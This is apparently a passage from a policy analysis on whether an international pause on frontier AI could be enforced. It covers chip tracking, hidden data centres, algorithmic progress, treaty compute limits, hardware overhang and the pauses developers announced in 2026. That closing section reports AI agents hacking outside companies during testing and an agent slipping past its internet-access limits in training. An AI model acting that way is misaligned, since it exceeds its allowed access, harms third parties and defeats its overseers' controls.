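Tracking new chips also looks manageable for now because very few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced chips, three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. If simpler chips became good enough, a secret factory might become possible, but it would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

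Finding undeclared chips is the task that eventually becomes impossible. The two researchers rely on a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample that could draw more than 10 megawatts (MW), roughly what 10,000 H100s need, and missed every one below that. Sites of that size have cooling plants that are unusually large for their buildings, while smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. There are also far more small sites. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide drawing more than 10 MW at 335 to 1,325, and the number drawing more than 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. Inspectors could plausibly visit a thousand sites, but 30,000 would be much harder.

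Koopmanschap and Barten therefore estimate that enforcement breaks down at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. In their summary, *Is a pause enforceable*, they conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as the largest computation a violator needs takes more chips than that.

The figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. A state that tried could probably hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult. They get a rough upper limit from production figures. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remainder could be traced too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which is a hundred times the breakdown point.

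The estimate of 10,000 could also be too high. It rests on one analysis of public satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, especially by combining images with electricity records, sales records and whistleblower reports. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only what is technically possible, not whether states would let inspectors in, how Washington and Beijing would check each other's work, or what would happen after inspectors found a violation. They also leave out consumer graphics chips, which are much weaker and far more common. A working figure of 10,000 seems reasonable for a company acting without its government's help, but 100,000 may be safer for a large state that deliberately hides a site.

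### What 10,000 chips cost

Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, 10,000 chips cost about $310 million. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of one H100 at $40,000, which raises the total to $400 million. These totals exclude the building, power supply and staff that a working site would need.

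A large AI company could easily afford a site at the breakdown point. The most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had hardware worth an estimated $7 billion and drew about 300 MW, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The site would cost about a twentieth as much and use about a thirtieth of the power. Many governments could also afford one. Iran, for example, spends several billion dollars a year on its armed forces.

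Cost would stop very few of the actors a pause is meant to restrain. They can't build AGI in secret today because it probably needs many more chips than they could hide. If it takes 500,000 H100s, the chips alone cost $16–20 billion, and a site that size would be almost impossible to miss. If inspectors can detect sites with as few as 10,000 chips, the pause becomes unenforceable once the chips needed for AGI cost around $300–400 million. If they can detect only sites with 100,000 or more, that happens at $3–4 billion.

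### How long a pause can hold

These quantities give a simple estimate of how long a pause can last. Let N be the number of chips that someone would need to train AGI in a year when the pause begins. Let B be the breakdown point, and let p be the factor by which the number of chips needed falls each year during the pause. After D years a violator needs N/p^D chips. The pause stops being enforceable when that number reaches B, so N/p^D = B, which gives

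D = ln(N/B) / ln(p)

Suppose N is 500,000, B is 10,000 and p is 2, so the requirement halves every year. Then D = ln(50)/ln(2) = 3.91/0.69, or about 5.6 years. The value of N is only illustrative, because nobody knows how many chips AGI would take, but it is in line with the "hundreds of thousands" that the Berkeley professors think would be needed to go significantly beyond GPT-6 Astra.

If governments wait a year, and the requirement falls by a factor of 6 a year without a pause, AGI will need only about 83,000 chips by the time they stop development. The pause would then last ln(8.33)/ln(2), or about 3.1 years. Waiting one year would shorten the pause by about two and a half years, and a violator could start building AGI about four years from now instead of 5.6. After a second year of waiting, the requirement would be 14,000 chips and the pause could be enforced for less than six months.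 A little over two years from now, no pause would be enforceable.

The table shows how long a pause that starts today would hold under other assumptions, always with N at 500,000.

| Largest site that inspectors might miss | Need falls 1.5 times a year | 2 times | 3 times | 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 15.3 years | 9.0 years | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 10,000 chips | 9.6 years | 5.6 years | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
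| 100,000 chips | 4.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |

Inspectors who could find sites a tenth the size would add about 3.3 years to the pause in the main example. Slowing the yearly fall in the computing needed for AGI from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.5 would add 4.0 years. Preventing research on better methods may therefore matter as much as a large improvement in detection, and arms inspectors have much less experience with it. The bottom row understates the problem, because with a breakdown point of 100,000 chips and a yearly fall by a factor of 6, a pause could no longer be enforced after a single year of waiting.

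N refers to a year-long training run, so AGI would arrive about a year after the pause became unenforceable. A violator would not gain much by training for longer. With the requirement halving each year, a two-year run needs half as many chips and can start a year earlier, but it finishes on the same date.

But better chips could shorten the pause. Satellites and electricity records reveal a site by its power use, and newer chips do more work per watt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that energy efficiency improves by a factor of 1.34 a year. If a violator could still get the newest chips and they kept improving at that rate, a 10 MW site could hold a third more H100-equivalents each year. With p at 2, the pause would then last about 4.0 years instead of 5.6.

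### How fast methods improve

The usual figure for algorithmic progress comes from Ho and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. They used data from 2012 to 2023 on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher rate, 16 to 60 times a year, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of capability levels on a widely used index, the paper picks out the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, then fits a line through them to measure how quickly the requirement fell. The median slope gives a factor of 16 a year and a weighted average gives 60, so the estimate is very uncertain even with the same data. The author expected a factor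 of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

The two estimates differ partly because the newer one includes post-training, which improved a great deal after 2023. Developers learned to train models to reason through problems, which raised their scores without much extra computing. The newer estimate also relies on benchmark scores, which developers may have learned to raise faster than the abilities behind them. The biggest difference may be that it measures how cheaply later developers can match a level already reached. They know that level is possible, and they can often train their models on a stronger model's answers.

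If a pause began before AGI existed, a violator would have no AGI to copy, so the catch-up rate probably overstates how fast the computing needed to build it would fall. The rate applies much better to a pause that begins after AGI exists, because a violator could then train on the AGI's answers or steal it. The computing needed to match it might fall by a factor of 16 or more in a year. Plans that would stop only at human level would therefore need much tighter control over access to the most capable models, because a leak could shorten the pause by several years.

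The factor of 6 in the example above lies between the two estimates. If the number of chips needed for AGI fell threefold during the year of waiting, the pause would hold for 4.1 years. With a 16-fold fall, it would hold for 1.6 years. With a 60-fold fall, AGI would need only 8,300 chips by the end of the year, and a pause would be unenforceable from its first day.

Nobody has measured p, the rate during a pause, because there has never been one. Even without large experiments, researchers could still run small ones and use existing AI models to design them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question of how much a ban on research could slow the fall in computing requirements to future research. The requirements may also fall in sudden jumps rather than steadily at the average rate. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut them by a factor of 7.2. If somebody discovered an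 equally good method during the pause in the main example, the pause would fail 2.8 years early, and inspectors might have no warning.

The minimum compute needed to train AGI may also be too low for a pause to be enforced. In a discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions from the AI Futures Project, one reader pointed out that a human brain is thought to run at about one petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP) per second, roughly the speed of a single H100. At that speed, 25 years of learning takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could perform in under a day. Nobody knows how to train an AI that efficiently, and evolution did some of the brain's learning in advance. But if the comparison is even roughly right, the laws of physics wouldn't keep the compute needed for AGI above the breakdown point.

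### MIRI's limits and its ban on research

Because of this uncertainty, MIRI's draft agreement sets very low limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, to prevent anyone from greatly improving a finished model. Any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about what a well-funded university laboratory has, would have to move to a monitored site.

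The other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined are more permissive. Al Ramiah and colleagues would cap training at 10^25 FLOP, and Miotti and the physicist Anthony Aguirre at 10^27. MIRI notes that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, so MIRI's ceiling would be less than a tenth of what those models used. A training run at MIRI's ceiling would cost around a million dollars.

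MIRI sets the limits so low mainly because nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take. If methods and data stay the same, developers can predict how a larger model will score on the narrow measure they use in training, but they can't reliably predict dangerous abilities from that score. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the sensible thing is to brake. It also expects the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, by which time 10^24 FLOP will be enough to train a more capable model than it is now. Today's best models may already be close to automating AI research, so MIRI would rather keep new ones below that level.

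One of MIRI's readers warned that governments might find these limits extreme, since the EU's AI Act starts its strictest rules for general-purpose models at 10^25 FLOP and California's law at 10^26. Another objected that if superintelligence needs only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about 28 hours, nobody could enforce a limit that low. That reader thought governments should plan on the assumption that they won't need such a low limit.

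Detection is also a problem at MIRI's actual limits. A group of 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI hopes somebody would notice a run that long. But it admits that inspectors probably can't reliably find groups that small. An undeclared site at the breakdown point would reach the ceiling in little more than a day, and in a year it could do about 300 times as much computing as the treaty allows in any run. MIRI's ceiling therefore does little to stop a large hidden project. It mainly limits what developers can do at monitored sites, which keeps the best legal models weaker and makes a declared run less likely to produce something dangerous by accident.

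The draft's ban on research would lengthen a pause more than any of its other parts. Scher and colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, because if computing needs fell threefold each year, the sites that inspectors have to find would shrink by the same factor. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor people's home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. Their ban covers methods that greatly reduce the computing needed for advanced AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across distant computers. At monitored sites, developers could use only methods from an approved list, so a new technique would be evidence that somebody had broken the rules.

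Scher and colleagues think governments could verify the ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using intelligence agencies, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research. This seems plausible for open work at known companies and much less so for a small team in a state laboratory. Verification also depends on research needing people. MIRI warns that the ban would become harder to verify if AI systems that can do frontier research on their own were widely available, so it has the best chance of working if the pause starts before then. Under the formula, this makes a late pause look worse, because starting late lowers N and probably raises p.

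### Secret state projects

A government that secretly broke a pause it had joined would be harder to police than a company. Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, estimates how much of the world's AI computing power China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of cheating. If China prepared for a year before the deal and both sides acted competently, it gives an 80% chance that the share would be between 0.1% and 1.4%. One of Plan A's co-authors puts the median at roughly 0.5% and thinks an American project could probably divert about the same share.

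By the time of the scenario's deal, the median amounts to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because there would be much more compute than there is now. Half a percent of the 20.2 million chips counted by Epoch AI is only about 100,000. That is still ten times the breakdown point for sites that nobody is trying to hide, and at the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out. With 100,000 hidden chips, the pause in the main example lasts 2.3 years instead of 5.6. With 1.5 million, the secret project would already have enough chips to build AGI on the day the pause began.

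The 1.5 million figure doesn't allow for the chance that somebody discovers the project later, and the authors say they are very uncertain about it. They are more confident that governments could find the great majority of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten reports their estimate as 98.5%, mostly because giant data centres are hard to hide and the rest appear in manufacturers' customer records. Today, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. For a pause, the number of chips that inspectors miss matters much more than the percentage they find.

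The records are also incomplete. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing capacity. Chinese officials may know about the smuggled chips and could declare them under a treaty. But American inspectors would have to judge whether the declaration was complete when their own estimate of the smuggled chips was uncertain by more than a million H100-equivalents.

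Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep up with visible projects. This argument works better for a slowdown than for a pause. In Plan A the visible projects keep advancing with far more chips, so a secret project a hundredth of their size would probably stay behind. Under a full pause the visible projects stop, so a secret project could catch up just by continuing. A small number of hidden chips is therefore more dangerous the longer and stricter the pause is. A pause as strict as MIRI's needs either very good detection or an effective ban on research.

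### States outside the agreement

Some countries might refuse to join. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China made an agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in only a couple of years. MIRI still thinks a pause can start without every state, because a coalition controlling chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could keep the others from building superintelligence.

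Nearly all AI chips depend on companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, so a coalition of those countries and China could refuse to sell chips or rent computers to anyone outside it. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out and become obsolete. Members would forbid their citizens to help foreign projects and would offer other work to AI researchers who might otherwise move abroad. The coalition would give countries that joined access to its data centres and restrict trade with those that stayed out.

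An outsider working openly is limited by how many chips it owns, and the size of site that inspectors can find hardly matters. If a country outside the agreement had 50,000 H100-equivalents and the other values were unchanged, it could start building AGI after ln(10)/ln(2), or about 3.3 years. With 1,000 chips, it would have to wait nine years. MIRI accepts that better methods could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take a state with few chips many years. The calculation supports that expectation only if the coalition gets the large holders of chips to join, which MIRI calls vital.

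This argument also depends on when the pause starts. China is trying to reproduce every step of the supply chain, though MIRI says its progress is slow. The coalition's control would weaken if more countries learned to make advanced chips, and if the pause began later, outsiders would already own more of them. MIRI advises starting to build the coalition now and letting other countries join over time.

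If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would first impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable the hardware. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world handles states that seek forbidden weapons. Sabotage has repeatedly set back Iran's nuclear programme, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. A coalition might be unwilling to attack a data centre in a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Against such a state it would have to rely on keeping chips out, starting before the state had enough of them.

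## What happens to the stock of chips during a pause

Developers could use chips that inspectors never find to break a pause while it is in force, but even known chips can do harm when it ends, because an agreement to stop training doesn't by itself stop factories from making more. If the stock keeps growing, developers will restart with far more computing power than they had when they stopped, and AI may then advance much faster than it would have without a pause. This build-up is known as a hardware overhang, and some people who worry about it call it "dry tinder".

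### How an overhang builds up

Suppose developers stop training when the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, and the stock keeps doubling every year. Three years later there are 160 million. The best AI is no more capable than before, but if training resumes, developers can train its successor on eight times as many chips and run eight times as many experiments. If AI systems are doing the research, developers can also run eight times as many copies. As a result, progress that would have taken years could take months.

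Chips that pile up during a pause would speed up research afterward, and Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Without a pause, developers reach AI better than the best human experts in 18 months. If they paused at the start of that period while chips kept piling up, Gan's equations imply that the same progress would take about 11 months after a one-year pause, six and a half months after a two-year pause, and one month after a five-year pause.

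The faster restart isn't more dangerous in this model, because the danger of training a stronger AI depends on how far capability rises, not how quickly. Each year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it was. People who fear an overhang think speed itself is dangerous, because researchers would have less time to notice that a new system was going wrong, governments would have less time to react, and one project might get so far ahead in a few weeks that nobody could stop it.

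AI Impacts, a research group, looked for hardware overhangs in other technologies and found none, but that doesn't settle whether a pause in AI would create one. A reader suggested that AI might be an exception. Many technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, so nothing accumulates when the research stops. AI may instead be limited by computing, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models.

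### How fast the stock is growing

The world's compute stock seems to be roughly doubling each year. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that the United States will produce about 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, which presumably includes chips that American firms design and have made in Taiwan. The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip equivalent to two to four H100s, depending on the kind of calculation. One year's production would therefore equal roughly 14–28 million H100s, compared with the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. China's Huawei would add only 1–2% as much as the United States.

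The leading developers' computing is growing faster than the world's as a whole. A member of the AI Futures Project estimates that the computing they use for experiments is roughly tripling each year, and expects this to slow to roughly doubling by 2030. Chip manufacturing capacity already limits this growth. The Center for a New American Security reports in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that demand has outrun production and that new capacity takes years to build.

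A pause would remove some of that demand. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing for research on making AI more capable and 19% for serving customers. Stopping that research would free more than three times as many chips as the company's customers now use, and it might not buy new ones for a while. Cheaper AI services would probably attract more customers, though, so the stock could start growing again. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use the spare chips to serve customers or do safety research. Both are good uses, but neither reduces the overhang, because the chips could go back to training as soon as the pause ended.

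Larsen and Dean, of the AI Futures Project, want to cap the share of chips that companies use for capability research and have auditors check how the chips are used. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, by about a year. Growth in the stock of chips helps explain why the delay is so short. If a company's computing triples every year, its 15% share would contain as many chips after about 16 months as its 64% share did at the start. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year to set up something more lasting.

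### Plan A's chip build-up

Plan A lets capability rise mainly through more chips rather than better methods. One of its co-authors argues that secret projects can use published methods, whereas governments can watch and defend data centres. He estimates that secret projects could use 38% of the total progress if companies published all their research, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy. More chips also let companies use safer methods that use computing power less efficiently.

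Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that holding back software while chips accumulate could greatly worsen the disaster that Plan A is meant to prevent. In Plan A's own figures, the compute stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or about 100-fold over the three years. One more year at that rate and six slower years add roughly another 100-fold by 2040, for a total of about 10,000-fold.

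The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, an explosion that would have lasted a year without the extra computing would go 25 times faster and take about two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, after four tenfold increases, the same explosion would go about 600 times faster and take less than a day.

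These results depend heavily on the fivefold estimate. Gan assumes that ten times as much computing makes research about 3.2 times faster. The AI Futures Project member who estimated the growth of experiment computing uses 2.5 times, but that figure is for research today, when extra chips don't also add researchers. The table applies all three figures to Forethought's increases in the compute stock.

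| Speed-up from ten times the compute | A year of progress takes, in 2033 | A year of progress takes, in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 3.2 times | 37 days | 4 days |
| 2.5 times | 58 days | 9 days |

Nobody has tested whether any of these relationships holds over a 10,000-fold increase. Some training steps have to run in sequence however many chips there are, so the 14 hours shouldn't be taken literally. But even under the lowest estimate, governments would have less than two months to deal with a collapse in 2033.

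The chance of a collapse matters as much as its speed. If the risk is the same every year, the 50% chance that Plan A's deal fails within ten years splits into 19% for the first three years and 31% for the next seven. About three fifths of the failures would come after year three, by which time the compute stock would have grown 100-fold.

Forethought points to two other things that would accumulate. Companies in Plan A could discover better methods but would have to publish them, and the governments' joint body would decide which were too dangerous to use. The forbidden methods would remain known, so anyone who left the deal could use them at once. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to set off an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

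How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Forethought grants that if an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster can't add much risk. But if the risk is only 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the build-up of chips could create a new danger.

### Data centres within the other side's reach

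Plan A addresses the problem with a safeguard called "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would work only while they received encrypted messages from the other country. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centres.

The plan uses sites in Mongolia and Canada because the owners couldn't defend sites so close to their rival, but could destroy the equipment as they left so the rival couldn't seize it. The co-author expects that if the sites were further away, the owners would be more likely to fight over them or not bother to destroy them. Each owner would also keep a smaller reserve of chips elsewhere to use if the deal failed.

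Forethought doubts that the safeguard would work quickly enough. If an intelligence explosion lasts two weeks, inspectors who need several days to be sure of a violation may be too late. The safeguard would also be harder to apply with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones within China's reach.

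Forethought mainly doubts whether a government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work, but it would work against Plan A, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres could expect to lose its own. It would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robots, which could otherwise rebuild the data centres quickly, so both countries might lose most of their economies. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger lobbying against destroying most of the economy.

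China would have an additional reason to hold back. In Plan A, it has 20% of the world's computing in 2040 and the United States has 35%, but the reserves are in proportion to their shares before the deal, which were 8% and 80%. If both sides carried out the threat, the American advantage would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1. Forethought also worries that nobody would carry out the threat, and that China would then enter the race in a much stronger position than it has today.

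As one remedy, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but it goes against Trump and Xi's agreement in November that humans must take part in military decisions. Governments would also have to trust AI with a decision to attack before they had solved the problem that prompted the pause.

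The faster chips accumulate, the less warning governments get. In Gan's hypothetical agreement, where computing doubles every six months, monitoring stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if both countries do verified safety research. Plan A's final pause is meant to last five years, but Plan A expects the stock to be growing much more slowly by then, by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year. At a factor of 1.6, Gan's equations imply that monitoring would stay worthwhile for roughly five years. If the stock didn't grow at all, warning times in the model wouldn't shrink.

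### Freezing chips while methods improve

Forethought's alternative is to ban the construction of data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If the agreement collapsed, there would then be much less computing power available for a race.

The drawback is that capability gained from better methods is probably harder to control, because developers short of chips will be tempted to use smaller models that reason in internal numbers instead of written words. Improved methods are also likely to leak. Forethought would respond by improving security and favouring methods that work only at large scale, or only on the official projects' own hardware.

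Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with better methods because that would make it easier to change course. If developers found they couldn't trust the new models, governments could allow more chips. Switching from more chips to better methods would mean persuading companies to destroy data centres and factories they had spent years building.

That argument works for a slowdown, but under a full pause nobody needs more training chips or better training methods. Both would have to be restrained, because freezing one while the other advances would weaken the pause. Better methods, for example, let a violator use a smaller site, as in the calculation of how long a pause can hold. Chips are easier to restrain because factories make them.

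### The hardwired pause

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that would allow new chips but send them only to monitored data centres. The regime would also ban training runs above a set size and let people keep using existing models. If nobody destroyed the chips, the overhang would grow under inspection, and its danger would depend on whether the inspectors were still there when the pause ended.

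Under the hardwired pause, factories would switch to inference-only chips, which can run approved models but not train new ones. Governments would register and monitor existing chips until there were enough inference-only chips to replace them.

Running a model requires a chip to read the model's weights and calculate with them. Training also requires it to work out how each weight should change and store the new value. A chip can specialise in running models and restrict the extra operations that training needs. The professors' article in Mint describes a stricter version, in which the weights of one approved model are built permanently into the circuits. Few companies want such chips now because a better model soon replaces the one built in. A ten-year pause would remove that disadvantage.

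An overhang would shrink under this plan, because the computing available for training would fall as the old chips disappeared. If the pause collapsed in its eighth year, developers would have to make new training chips before they could race. The factories would still be running and could switch back to making those chips, but governments would see the switch and have some time to respond. Internationally run "scientific preserves" would also keep some training-capable chips for research declared in advance.

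*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of manufacturing inference-only chips as medium and estimates that it would take one to four years. Some of today's specialised inference chips could be adapted for training without much effort, so designers would have to deliberately make the new chips bad at training and expect people to try to get around the limits. If that work began only when the pause did, governments might have to guard the old chips for four years or do without them. The development work doesn't need a treaty, so it could begin now.

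The plan also depends on finding almost every existing chip. Krueger writes that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of them. By Epoch AI's count, the missing 0.1% would be about 20,000 chips. That is far fewer than the 300,000 left by Plan A's estimate, but still twice the site size at which enforcement may break down. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and co-author of the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that AI chips leave long paper trails because businesses report such purchases to lower their taxes. Tax records should work well for tracing American companies' chips, but they are less reassuring about chips smuggled into China, whose number is uncertain by more than a million H100-equivalents.

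A hardwired pause would probably be easier for the public to accept than a ban on new AI chips, since people would keep today's AI services and might get them more cheaply. The Berkeley professors warn that companies whose models were approved could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Inference-only chips also wouldn't stop research on training methods. People could still use the approved models to help find more efficient ways to train AI, and those methods would be available to whoever next had chips for training.

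### A moratorium on making AI chips

One writer argued in early 2026 for the simpler measure of immediately halting the production and sale of AI chips for data centres, using export controls on chip-making machines and agreements with the factories. The writer reasoned that ideas and software spread too easily to control and that a data centre is easy to hide, while an advanced chip factory costs more than $20 billion and takes years to build.

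The same writer argued that safety work inside the leading companies gains little time. Nobody can enforce safeguards on models that anyone can download, and these catch up with the best models in roughly three to fifteen months. A chip moratorium would limit the computing power available to train stronger models, though it wouldn't remove the ones people already have.

Stopping chip production looks easier than most of what a pause requires. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the supply chain. Some factories that make AI chips also make chips for phones, but inspectors could check that they had stopped making AI chips, so consumer products need not suffer much. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chip-making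 equipment as well as the chips.

The moratorium's proposer expected it to cost trillions of dollars, and scientists also use AI chips for weather models and medical imaging. A hardwired pause would avoid part of that cost by keeping the factories busy. But it can't fully replace a halt in the first years, because factories can't switch to inference-only chips until those chips exist.

One proposed answer to the overhang problem was for governments to lift the moratorium gradually, letting the stock of chips grow in small steps. That works if they end it on purpose. If the moratorium collapsed, developers could combine the old chips with every method discovered in the meantime, although they would have thousands of times less computing power than after the same collapse in Plan A in 2040.

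Krueger wants an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium" on AI development, and says that banning new data centres isn't enough. A ban in one place can slow the growth of the local stock of chips, but chipmakers will sell the chips to someone else.

### Why the date of a chip freeze matters so much

Early in 2026, a member of the AI Futures Project used the group's forecasting model to estimate what would happen if computing power for experiments and training stopped growing but developers could keep using the chips they had. The calculation used Kokotajlo's assumptions and tracked two milestones: an automated coder, which can take over the programming work in AI research, and superintelligence.

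| Growth in computing stops | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

Freezing the stock of chips in 2027 would delay the automated coder by about nine years, compared with about one year for a freeze in 2029. Superintelligence would arrive after 2044 with the earlier freeze and around early 2035 with the later one, so waiting two years would bring it forward by nine years or more.

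The difference is so large because a freeze removes only the growth that hasn't happened yet. In the model, a freeze at the start of 2027 removes about three years of rapid growth in computing that would otherwise come before the automated coder. By 2029, developers have already had two of those years and increased their computing roughly four- to ninefold. They also need only about 1.2 more years of normal progress to reach the automated coder, so they can get there with the chips they have.

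A freeze also takes time to slow research on methods. The forecaster estimated that growth in computing provides about 70% of the growth in research effort, and growth in the number of researchers provides the rest. Nothing changes on the first day, because the laboratories can run the same experiments as the day before. As the shortfall in chips grows, progress on methods slows towards 30% of its normal rate, averaging about half the normal rate over the first 12 years. Developers also lose the gains from ever larger training runs, and the two losses together make progress about four times slower.

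These figures come from surveys and interviews, and the forecaster used several simplifications. The model leaves out AI that designs better chips. Such AI would speed up progress without a freeze, so a freeze is probably more effective than the table shows. One sceptic in the same discussion thought the chips already in place were enough for AI far beyond human ability, and guessed that ending production would multiply the remaining time by 1.3 to 3. The 2029 result falls within that range, since the wait for the automated coder grows from 1.2 years to 2.2, while the 2027 result is above it.

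A freeze would help a global pause even if it couldn't stop AI by itself. If the computing needed for AGI would otherwise fall threefold a year, halving the pace of progress on methods would slow that to a factor of about 1.7 a year. The pause in the earlier example, with 500,000 chips needed and 10,000 hidden, could then hold for about seven years instead of 3.6.

The most favourable date in the table is less than a month away, and no government is about to stop chip production. The 2029 date may also be too late, because Kokotajlo forecast in July 2026 that the automated coder would arrive before then.

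## Whether a pause becomes easier or harder to agree as AI advances

No government is ready to stop training or chip production today, so people who want a global pause have to judge whether governments will be more willing later. Dickens expects them to be less willing, because AI will be worth more each year and companies and states will have more to lose by stopping. Other campaigners expect governments to become more willing as fear grows. They think AI systems will cause more damage, take more jobs, and act enough like people that voters start to treat them as dangerous strangers. Both pressures can grow at once, and events in 2026 give some evidence about each.

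### What stopped in 2026

The U.S. Commerce Department forced the first stop in June with an order that led Anthropic to disable its strongest models. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, Anthropic pointed out that people could already reproduce the vulnerability behind the order in rival systems. The order worked quickly, but it may have done little to reduce the danger that prompted it.

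In mid-July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its systems were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, and Google admitted on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. These four leading American developers made their disclosures within nine weeks.

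On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The pause covered the part that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Less than a week after that run restarted, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

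The second pause was much broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and within five days said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Tool use means letting a model act through other software, such as a web browser. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to OpenAI's agents probing American government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in its new safeguards. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

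Anthropic's stops were narrower. In August it halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 30 November it postponed the pre-training of its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said no security incident prompted this delay, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Smaller research runs continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

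Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

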